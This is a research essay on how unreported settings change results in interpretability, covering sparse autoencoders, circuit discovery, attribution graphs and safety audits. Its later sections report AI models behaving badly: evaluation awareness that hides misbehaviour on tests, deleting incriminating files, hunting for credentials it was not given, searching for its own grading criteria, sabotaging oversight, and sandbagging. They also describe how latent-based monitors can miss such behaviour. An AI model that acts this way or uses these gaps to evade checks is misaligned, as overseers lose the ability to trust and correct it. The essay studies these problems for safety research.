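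Wider dictionaries need longer windows for detecting dead latents. The GPT-4o SAE has 2.1 million latents and k = 64, so its average latent fires on about one token in 33,000. In a 20,480-token window, that latent would look dead about 54% of the time. The length of a window set in batches also depends on the batch size. Five of that SAE's batches contain about 660,000 tokens, which would be long enough for the average latent, but a latent that fires a tenth as often would still look dead about 13% of the time.

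A long window also delays the revival of latents that really are dead. A window of 10 million tokens is a tenth of a 100-million-token run. In a run of 5 million, no latent can ever qualify as dead, so the extra loss never switches on. Ghosh and colleagues use this loss in their BatchTopK SAEs but don't give the window. If it was 10 million and the smallest runs used each activation only once, those runs trained with no revival, which could partly explain their 2% match with the reference.

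## Thresholds and ablation choices in circuit discovery

Training an SAE takes hours, so few researchers try many settings. Circuit discovery, the search for the small part of a model that produces a given behaviour, is much faster, and one recent study evaluated it under more than 15,000 combinations of settings. Most pairs of the resulting circuits had almost nothing in common. Some of this variation comes from the model itself and some from circuits too poor for anyone to use, but a good deal comes from choices that researchers often treat as details in their papers.

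### Finding a circuit step by step

The most studied behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Anna and Paul left the office, Paul handed the keys to", a model should continue with "Anna". Circuit discovery treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately. Each edge connects one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, 12 MLPs and 32,491 edges.

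Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version. Changing the second "Paul" to a third name, for example, leaves the model little reason to prefer Anna to Paul.
2. Score each edge by how much the output changes when the edge carries its activation from the corrupted prompt instead of the original one.
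3. Keep the edges with the largest scores, and drop any that no longer connect to the rest.
4. Run the model on the original prompts with every edge outside the circuit corrupted, and measure how much of the behaviour survives.

The result of the last step is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the output measure, C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every activation ablated, meaning replaced by another value. For IOI, m is usually the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Paul". If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for the fully ablated model and 3.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for a faithfulness of at least 0.85, using 1% to 2% of the edges.

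### What replaces an activation

The replacement value can be zero, the component's average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt. A toy model shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the logit difference is a × b, where a is the output of head A and b is the output of head B. Head A identifies the right name, so a is 2 on the original prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. Head B carries something that never varies, such as token positions, so b is always 1. The whole model scores 2 × 1 = 2 on the original prompt. We then test a circuit that contains only head A.

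| Replacement | b | Circuit's score | Everything ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | (0 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 0 |
| Mean of the two prompts | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 × 1 = 0 | (2 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 1 |
| Value on the corrupted prompt | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | −2 × 1 = −2 | (2 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 1 |

The same circuit fails completely or passes perfectly depending on the ablation method, and both results are valid because the methods test different things. Zero ablation tests what the model needs to do the task at all, while the other two methods test what makes the model treat these prompts differently.

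*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One edge carried only token positions, so replacing its value with one from another prompt changed nothing. An earlier study had counted that edge as part of the correct circuit, which is right under zero ablation, but had tested search methods that use values from other prompts. The methods therefore seemed to miss part of the circuit. When the reference circuit was based on the same kind of ablation as the methods, and two of the three methods were adapted to score edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

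Miller and colleagues also retested the best-known IOI circuit for GPT-2 Small, which had an original score of 87%. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes raised the score, while using values from other prompts, or ablating at every token position, lowered it. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others below 0%. No two of the seven earlier studies they surveyed used the same combination.

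Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the tokens that matter. An influential study used this method to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle layers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with noise and with swapped names, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but swapping names produced hardly any peak. Across versions of the experiment, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

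Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model instead of just removing information. In GPT-2 Small, certain heads copy the name they attend to. On ordinary IOI prompts, these heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name, but with noise they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the other. They therefore recommend swapping words where possible, though they don't claim that results from noise are illusory. Results also depend on which word is corrupted. Corrupting the second "Paul" missed most of the three name-copying heads, while corrupting the first "Paul" and "Anna" found all three with almost every technique.

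The best replacement value also depends on the test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measured how far circuits of various sizes were from reproducing the model's behaviour, with 0 as the best score. For IOI on GPT-2 Small, a fast scoring method got 0.03 with values from another prompt and 0.29 with averages, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. But the test also used values from another prompt, which favours circuits found the same way. On a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, averages did better, ranking true edges above false ones 78% of the time, compared with 73% for values from another prompt.

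### The output measure

Circuit discovery can miss components when the metric has a lower bound. One head in the IOI circuit works against the right answer, so restoring its original activation in the corrupted run should lower the probability of the right name. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, that probability already averaged 0.03, so it could fall by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which meant −0.027 or lower. The head's effect was −0.022, so they missed it when they measured probability. They detected it when they measured the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

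The order of averaging and dividing can also change a circuit's faithfulness score. Suppose the whole model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, the circuit's are 3 and 1, and the fully ablated model scores 0 on both. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first substantially raised the IOI circuit's score, and that some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. They took the spread as a sign that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

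*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives a less worrying explanation for the extreme scores. They tended to occur on prompts where the whole model's outputs for the two answers were nearly equal, so calculating the score meant dividing by a number close to zero. Before the division, the gap between circuit and model was usually smaller on those prompts than on others. This explains the enormous percentages, but it doesn't show that a circuit with an average score of 87% works on every prompt.

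### Five integration steps

Testing every edge separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each edge's change in activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that activation. This fails if the output has levelled off. Suppose an edge's activation is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 4 on the original, and the output rises by 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The edge's true effect is 1, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero.

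Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over m evenly spaced steps between the corrupted and original inputs. In the toy case, five steps put the activation at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is 1 at the first step and zero at the others, so the score is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. The score would be zero with three steps, because none would fall on the rise, and 0.96 with 50.

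Hanna and colleagues report that a small number of steps works in practice on real tasks. They used five in their experiments on GPT-2 Small and justified the choice in an appendix. Mueller and colleagues, citing them, then used five on models of up to 8 billion parameters. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) also used five, on versions of GPT-2 Small. Unlike many SAE settings, this default came with a justification, but a larger model might need a different value. A simple check is to double the number of steps and see whether the circuit changes.

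More steps won't fix every error in EAP-IG, which multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, as if the activation moved evenly from one step to the next. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change in activation during that step. They compared the two methods on four models, drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same pool of about 10,000. The circuits from their method overlapped across sets at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, with about the same faithfulness. Some of the instability in circuits therefore comes from scoring error that better methods can reduce.

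### Where to stop pruning

A circuit's size depends on how much faithfulness we require, so the choice of threshold can change which of two circuits is smaller. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small once normally and once on inputs altered to mislead it, then compared the sizes of the two versions' IOI circuits. The table shows the number of edges needed to reach each level of faithfulness.

| Training | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
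|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% faithfulness, the normal model needs fewer edges than the adversarially trained one. At 85% they need the same number, and at 95% the normal model needs eight times as many. Elimadi only counts subgraphs with at least 85% faithfulness as circuits, so the ranking doesn't reverse under that rule. But testing only at 85%, the level Hanna and colleagues aimed for, would have shown no difference. The advantage at 90% and 95% held for all the adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks, and for a pair trained on different text.

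Mueller and colleagues avoid picking one threshold by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and taking the area under the curve. This is sensible for ranking methods, but it gives more weight to larger circuits. Circuits with between half and all of the edges make up half of the area, while those with 2% or fewer make up only 2%. The score therefore depends very little on the small circuits that people try to read. In Elimadi's data, the normal model scores higher than the adversarial one on a similar area measure, 0.87 to 0.60, even though the adversarial model needs far fewer edges at high faithfulness.

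A researcher can also replace the threshold with a statistical test. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* sets its cut-off to control the chance of including any edge that has no real effect. The user must still choose an acceptable error rate, but unlike an arbitrary score cut-off, an error rate means the same thing from one model to another.

The easiest check is to move each threshold and count what changes. *Beyond Patching* (2026) did this for its own method, which sorts 168 parts of a model by whether they serve several kinds of task or only one. Moving four of its five thresholds by 20% reclassified at most three parts. Moving the fifth, which decides when a part counts as universal, made a real difference, though both task-specific groups stayed large. This check shows readers which of the paper's numbers depend on a judgement call, information that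 few papers on circuits provide.

### How much circuits vary

Researchers often compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-IG on 100 random resamples of each dataset, with up to three models and three tasks. The index averaged 0.56 across models and tasks. They suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

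The variation in discovered circuits starts with the edge scores, which differ from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of an edge, computed without gradient approximation, often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With EAP, which approximates these effects using gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over a different limited set of prompts can therefore easily change which edges land just above the cut-off.

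But the 0.56 includes circuits that hardly work. On IOI with Llama 3.2 1B, the resampled circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, and their average overlap was 0.39. Circuits from newly generated IOI datasets gave a different answer on only 15% of prompts and had an overlap of 0.86. New prompts should change a circuit at least as much as resampling old ones, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts. For GPT-2 Small on IOI, the overlap was 0.67 with resampling, which is below the proposed minimum, and 0.88 with new data, which is above it.

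The evidence that settings change which circuit is found is stronger where the circuits perform similarly. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B. On a task about comparing years, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts. Yet one configuration, which took the median score across prompts instead of the sum and ablated with values from other prompts instead of averages, produced a 10-edge circuit that shared only three edges with the 28-edge reference circuit.

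The circuit found can also depend on details that few people would think to report, such as the order in which a search visits components. ACDC, an older search method, works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) kept the threshold fixed and changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer, and the circuits varied substantially. Backup components would explain this. If either of two heads can do a job, the search drops whichever it visits first, because the other can still do the job, and then keeps the second because it has no backup left.

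*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), the largest test so far, studied IOI on GPT-2 Small under a plan fixed in advance. It crossed seven choices, including the scoring method, the ablation, the evaluation measure and the size threshold, and took every option from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how widely it is spread. The typical pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges, and 73% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

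Using a single evaluation measure lowered the figure from 73% to 59%, while using a single ablation lowered it only to 70%. Comparing circuits of equal size only on which layers they pointed to gave 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. This comparison is fairer because circuits of different sizes naturally produce different statements about how spread out the computation is.

Even so, a careful researcher would reject many of these circuits. A third had only ten edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%, close to guessing between two names. More than half came from a single evaluation measure, which only 13 of its 3,960 candidates failed, while 78% failed another. But 57% of pairs with 2,000 edges still gave different statements, so tiny circuits don't explain all the differences. Mahale covers one model and one task, so the figures may not carry over to others.

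Circuits sometimes differ because the model itself uses different mechanisms. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small handles subject-verb agreement with two groups of circuits that barely overlap, depending on the sentence template. Pooling templates would then average several mechanisms together. Running the search separately for each template can reveal this problem, which no choice of threshold can fix.

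Low overlap also doesn't prove that two circuits compute different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) changed the input statistics but kept the task fixed, and found circuits with different edges that performed the same computation. Mahale checked for such shared computation and found little sign of it. At every circuit size, two circuits got the same prompts right hardly more often than expected from their accuracies alone.

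Several groups have started to use the variation instead of ignoring it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

### Pruning defaults for attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are a newer kind of circuit that explains a model's output on a single prompt. Their nodes are mostly transcoder latents, so a graph also depends on the transcoders' dictionary size and sparsity. The full graph is too large to read, so the user has to prune it.

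The main open-source tool is circuit-tracer, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, introduced as a library for finding, visualising and verifying such circuits. The option list on PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* gives these defaults:

| Option | Default |
|---|---|
| Node threshold | 0.8 |
| Edge threshold | 0.98 |
| Maximum number of latents | 7,500 |
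| Output tokens to explain | At most 10, covering 95% of the probability |

The two thresholds are shares of total influence. If five nodes account for 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the influence on the output, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three, 0.9 keeps four and 0.95 keeps all five. The option list explains what each threshold does but not why the values are 0.8 and 0.98.

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, varied both thresholds in experiments on short factual prompts, 50 for Gemma 2 2B and 20 for Llama 3.2 1B. Parekh computed each graph once and then pruned it with nine pairs of thresholds, some strict on nodes and loose on edges and others the reverse. On average, two prunings of the same graph had a Jaccard index of 0.33 on Gemma and 0.35 on Llama.

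The 0.33 figure reflects a large change, but Parekh chose the nine pairs to differ from one another, so it doesn't show the effect of a small move away from the defaults. A second analysis used three pairs, with the default in the middle: (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99). All three pairs kept only 625 edges in common, or 2.5% of the edges kept by any pair. The other reported figures imply that the default kept roughly 6,800 edges and the loosest pair about 25,000. Someone who describes a default graph as the model's mechanism is therefore describing a graph about ten times larger than the strictest version and about a quarter the size of the loosest.

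Parekh recommends keeping only the edges that survive every pruning. To test whether the nodes they connect matter, Parekh copies those nodes' activations from a prompt with a different answer and measures how far the output moves towards that answer. On 20 prompts, copying these stable nodes moved the output by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes of similar influence. Copying every node kept by at least one pruning moved it by 34.2, so the stable nodes account for a little over half of that effect.

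### Circuits as hypotheses

Researchers who use these tools can reply that a circuit is only a hypothesis. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that attribution graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. On this view, a graph suggests which parts of the model to examine, and researchers then use separate interventions to test whether those parts do what the graph implies. If a graph suggests that a latent for Texas leads the model to answer "Austin", a researcher can replace it with one for California and see whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". If it does, that is good evidence for the hypothesis, whatever threshold produced the graph.

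This is a fair answer to much of the evidence on instability, since two researchers can start from different graphs and still agree on an intervention's effect. It works less well for whatever the search left out, because an intervention can show that an edge doesn't belong in a circuit, but nobody tests a component that pruning has already removed, such as the head that Zhang and Nanda missed when they measured probability. Claims that a circuit is complete, or that a model has no other route to a behaviour, therefore still depend on the threshold.

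Interventions can also work on the prompts they were derived from and fail on others. For example, when Wu and colleagues took a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, the model favoured singular verbs. A confirming test is therefore much more informative on sentence templates that were not used to find the circuit.

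## Undisclosed settings in evidence about model safety

In February 2024 a reader tried to reproduce the scores in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Joseph Bloom's SAE release, and got much higher losses. GPT-2's normal prediction loss is about 3.3. With SAE reconstructions replacing the real activations, Bloom had reported a loss of 3.33 at layer 1 and 3.45 at layer 7, while the reader got 6.45 and 4.38. But their L0 values nearly matched (about 15 at layer 1 and just under 60 at layer 7), so they seemed to be running the same SAEs on much the same activations.

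Bloom and the reader considered whether the cause was the wrong layer, padding tokens, different text, or a bias term that their codebases might have handled differently. Bloom put the odds of a simple bug at 80%. They found some small discrepancies. Bloom's formula for explained variance left out a step, which made the scores slightly too high, and the reader had counted live latents on only 8,192 tokens, too few to catch rare ones. But Logan Riggs found that the main cause was context length. Bloom had evaluated the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and the reader had used longer ones. The reconstructions got much worse beyond 128 tokens. When the reader limited passages to that length, the results matched Bloom's.

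Both sets of scores were correct for the text they were measured on. Bloom's post gave λ, the learning rate, the number of tokens and the training text, but left out the context length, which appeared only with the training code. The reader's own SAEs for Pythia-70M did not show the drop, even though their training passages were also at most 128 tokens long. This may be because GPT-2 and Pythia encode token positions differently, or because the reader trained on passages of varying length.

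Anyone could download Bloom's model, SAEs and code, so two people could settle the question in a comment thread. Much of the interpretability evidence about whether a model is safe comes from companies studying their own closed models, and outsiders can't check it this way.

### Three safety findings and their settings

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* discloses the most. OpenAI's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow fields such as car maintenance, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Using an SAE, the team found a "toxic persona" latent that had become more active. Steering towards this latent made the original GPT-4o misbehave, while steering away from it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The team concluded that this latent and a few related ones control the effect, and suggested that SAEs could become part of an early-warning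 system.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a 2025 model, discusses evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. Over the course of training, latents for fake or fictional content became more active on Anthropic's misalignment tests. When Anthropic steered the model away from latents like these, misbehaviour sometimes increased. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of the model's improvement over earlier models on some of these tests.

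The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports similar experiments, which found a weaker effect. Anthropic also examined a transcript in which the model read fake search results about Anthropic and left them out of its answer. Latents labelled "ignoring prompt injections", "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were active. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model recognised the results as an attack and internally treated leaving them out as a kind of concealment.

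The table shows what each document discloses about this work. Steering strength is a fraction of the typical length of an activation vector.

| Setting | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 2.1 million | Not stated | About 3 million |
| L0 | k = 64 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Layer | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| SAE training data | 136 billion tokens of pre-training text | Not stated | Not stated |
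| Context length | 1,024 tokens | Not stated | Not stated |
| Seed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| How the team chose latents | Largest rise in activity after fine-tuning, then steering tests | Largest rise in activity during training, plus ad hoc searches | Best at separating chosen datasets, then manual inspection |
| Steering strength | Up to 0.75, chosen separately for each latent | Tuned ad hoc, value not stated | 0.25 |
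| Steering with random latents or directions | Not stated | Ten random latents | Random latents |

The size of the Sonnet 4.5 SAE can be partly inferred from its latent numbers. One latent is numbered 1,016,802, so if Anthropic numbers them in order, the SAE has more than a million. Anthropic also checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across versions of the model, which matters because the SAE was trained on only one version.

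The effect of the undisclosed context lengths is harder to assess. OpenAI's test questions are mostly a sentence or two, far below 1,024 tokens. Anthropic's scenarios can include long chains of emails and tool calls, which may be longer than the passages its SAEs trained on. It is unknown whether reconstruction gets worse on these scenarios, as it did for GPT-2. Researchers could find out by measuring reconstruction on the test transcripts.

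### How strength changes a steering result

The strengths in the table are at least in comparable units. If a latent's direction is perpendicular to an activation vector, adding it at 0.25 of the vector's length turns the vector by about 14 degrees, adding it at 0.4 by about 22, and at 0.75 by about 37. A large enough addition in almost any direction will disrupt a model, so an experimenter has to find a strength that has a visible effect without making the output incoherent.

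*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) shows how much can depend on that choice. It steered three latents together and counted how often words from a target group appeared on prompts that invite introspection and on control prompts. It also used an automatic pattern check to look for garbled text.

| Coefficient | Introspective prompts | Control prompts | Flagged as garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
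| −1,000 | 0% | 0% | 30.6% |
| −500 | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| 0 | 75% | 2.8% | 0% |
| +500 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 0% |
| +1,000 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 100% |

Steering at +500 inserts the same words on control prompts as on introspective ones. Someone who tried only +500 on introspective prompts would miss this and conclude that the latents promote introspective language. At −500 the words vanish, but this isn't good evidence that the latents are necessary, because the output also collapses into placeholder text. The pattern check mostly missed this collapse, so the coherence check is another setting that can change the conclusion.

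Steering strength can reverse the direction of an effect. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a session in which the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it hadn't been given. Steering away from an "unsafe and risky code" latent reduced this behaviour, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards the latent also reduced it, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In other scenarios, moderate steering towards such a latent increased the bad behaviour, but at higher strengths refusals replaced it. Anthropic suspects that the latents represent both the action and its negative connotation. A test at only one strength could therefore have suggested that the latent makes the model either more or less dangerous.

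Steering with random directions as a control helps separate a latent's own effect from the effect of any steering of the same size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls a matched random control mandatory for its own interventions, because features in superposition overlap. In Anthropic's automated audits of Opus 4.5, steering away from evaluation-awareness vectors modestly increased misbehaviour, but steering away from random latents had similar but weaker effects. On tests of deception and sycophancy, random latents sometimes changed the scores as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors. Without the control, Anthropic could easily have attributed all of these changes to evaluation awareness.

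The control for Sonnet 4.5 was cleaner, but it leaves some doubt. Anthropic tested 14 vectors: ten SAE latents and four derived from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions on the 100 test prompts. Steering with the most effective vectors raised the rate to 8–9%, while ten random latents left it at zero.

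That is good evidence against sampling noise, but weaker evidence that the chosen vectors are special, because Anthropic tried more of them than random ones. If all 24 vectors were interchangeable, the most harmful one would be among the 14 chosen ones 58% of the time (14/24). The number of chosen vectors that had any effect matters more. If at least five did and none of the random ones did, the probability of such a split by chance would be below 5%.

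The random latents also had the same length as the chosen latents, but not as the four contrast vectors, whose lengths varied. One of these, "Testing vs. Conversation", produced the card's main example of misbehaviour, in which the model deleted incriminating files. The comparison with random latents therefore doesn't rule out that the vector's length alone caused the deletion. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a strength of 0.25 for all its vectors, which removes this problem.

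Anthropic also reports that even its worst-case attempts did not make Sonnet 4.5 more misaligned than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts. But with 100 prompts, a rate of 9% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and steering at layers or strengths that Anthropic did not try could have raised the rate further. In an earlier version of the model, steering did sometimes push the rate above Sonnet 4's.

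OpenAI doesn't describe a random control, but it has most of the data for one. Its team steered 1,000 candidate latents at a strength of 0.4 and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. The results for the other 960 would show whether steering at that strength usually causes misalignment. A purely generic effect is unlikely, because different latents produced different kinds of misbehaviour (the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors). Steering away from the latents also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models while incoherence stayed at or below 10%.

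### How researchers choose latents

OpenAI ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning, kept the top 1,000 as candidates, and used steering to narrow them to ten. It named each latent by its rank, so the toxic persona latent is #10, and the final ten also include #340, #401 and #573.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) follows a similar procedure but takes only the top 200 latents in each field, then selects among them by hand. That cut-off would have removed six of OpenAI's ten latents and left the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents.

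The ranking also depends on the text used to produce it. OpenAI's main ranking used 44 questions already known to bring out the misbehaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have. When the team ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic persona latent fell to 58th and two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor could plausibly read through 100 latents, which is encouraging for the main finding, but one who stopped at 50 would have missed the toxic persona latent.

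A change in a latent's activity is also only a rough guide to what the latent does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) picked ten latents per task by a statistical score and then steered them. The median score was 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and the score had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the task–latent pairs, depending on the setting. At 50%, the score gives no information about the direction of the effect. OpenAI and Anthropic reduce this problem by steering the latents they select, but steering can't recover a latent that the ranking left out.

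*Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary change a model's behaviour at lower strengths than isolated ones, because pushing on one latent also pushes on its neighbours. OpenAI screened all 1,000 candidates at a strength of 0.4 and adjusted the strength only for the last 40, so it may have dropped isolated latents that matter but need a stronger push. Nobody has shown that this happened.

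After choosing a latent, researchers label it, usually from the passages that activate it most. A "fraud/deception" latent in Opus 4.5 activated when users asked the model to play a human character, even in harmless training exercises for call centre staff. Anthropic was concerned that the model had learned to associate role-play with deception. The label may also be too narrow. A latent for pretending to be someone else would activate on both scams and role-play. So might a latent that mixes two features because L0 was too low. An SAE with a higher L0 might separate the two features, though Anthropic doesn't report trying one.

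For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used latents to screen transcripts during training. It flagged transcripts in which a chosen latent's peak activity was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set, grouped them, and reviewed the most concerning groups by hand. Reviewers following one flag found a session in which the model had searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. The percentile determines how many transcripts need review. With 50 independent latents, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold by chance. The threshold is useful for finding cases to read, but the number of flags is a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves.

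### What a missing latent shows

Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 4.5 before and after training "surfaced no deception or secrecy-related features". Anthropic offers this as one reason to doubt that the model was strategically fooling its testers, but adds that the experiments were "far from airtight". The comparison looked for latents that changed during training, so the SAE could still have had a latent for deception. The comparison would miss a latent that was equally active before and after, and one that changed only a little could be ranked too low for anyone to notice.

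The SAE could also lack a suitable latent. A narrow dictionary may be too small to include a rare concept, a low L0 may merge it with another concept, and training with a different seed can produce many different latents. The SAE may also have been trained on text or at a layer where the concept rarely appears. Anthropic's SAE for Opus 4.5 did have latents related to deception, so Anthropic's methods can produce such latents, at least in a different model.

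These possibilities make not finding a latent weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive in some particular way. If it is, the analysis has a 50% chance of finding a convincing latent, and if it isn't, a 5% chance of a false alarm. Finding the latent raises our estimate from 10% to 53%, while not finding it lowers the estimate only to 5.5%. If the analysis caught 90% of deceptive models instead of 50%, not finding the latent would lower the estimate to 1.2%.

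More seeds would help if SAEs miss the latent mainly by chance. If three independent SAEs each have a 50% chance of finding it, finding nothing lowers the estimate to 1.6%. But SAEs with the same width, L0 and layer could all miss it for the same reason, so their results are not independent. Varying those settings as well would make a negative result more convincing.

The detection rate in this example is made up. To estimate a real one, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. They can get these from auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another team or an AI agent tries to find it. Marks and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and their games included a model with a hidden objective. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes the games as controlled tests of whether a tool can uncover something that ordinary prompting doesn't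 reveal.

An auditor's success with several tools doesn't show which one was responsible. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) therefore measures how much better an AI agent does with a tool than without it. *AuditBench* (2026) compares tools across 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Tools that only prompt the model, with some automation, did best overall, while tools that use its internals helped on some models.

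*AuditBench* also found that results often failed to carry over to models whose hidden behaviour was trained differently. A detection rate from one set of models may therefore be wrong for another, and nobody knows which set best resembles a model that develops a bad behaviour on its own.

Practical limits also decide which tools auditors use. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looking for models that deliberately underperform did not use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. After the game, researchers who already knew the answers tried a public SAE for the original Llama 3.3 70B. They found latents that could count as weak evidence that a model was making mistakes on purpose, but remained "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped during the game. Using a public SAE avoids the extra training, but its latents come from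 the model before anyone trained the hidden behaviour into it.

### Findings with independent support

As with circuits, a finding from an SAE depends less on the SAE's settings if other kinds of evidence support it, as they do for OpenAI's persona finding. OpenAI trained the reasoning model o3-mini to give bad answers and found that it sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning, which can be read without an SAE. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites several studies that reached similar conclusions by other methods. In one, separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction in activation space. A different SAE seed might have split the toxic persona latent in two or given it another label, but it wouldn't have changed those results.

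The toxic persona latent also passed some tests that were not used to select it. When OpenAI fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data, the latent's activity rose at only 5% bad data. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The models with 5% bad data still scored zero on the misalignment test, so whether the rise at 5% is an early warning or a false alarm depends on where an auditor sets the threshold.

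The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests. The latent was not very active in models trained on human-written data, though some of those models gave mildly misaligned answers. OpenAI thinks those answers have a different cause, related to incoherence, but a monitor that tracked only this latent would have missed them.

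The Sonnet 4.5 finding doesn't depend entirely on the SAE either. The contrast vectors come directly from pairs of prompts, with no dictionary size or L0 to choose. Steering away from them also made the model mention less often that it was being tested. The evidence from natural behaviour is weaker. For each of 100 prompts, Anthropic sampled ten responses from an earlier version of the model and checked whether the latents' activity predicted which responses would be misaligned. The prediction was better than chance, but Anthropic calls it "quite weak".

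Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 continue the transcript in which it left out the search results, this time as a document analysing the conversation. Of 30 analyses, 12 mentioned that the omission could seem uncooperative or deceptive. This partly agrees with the "holding back one's true thoughts" latent, though most analyses judged the response appropriate.

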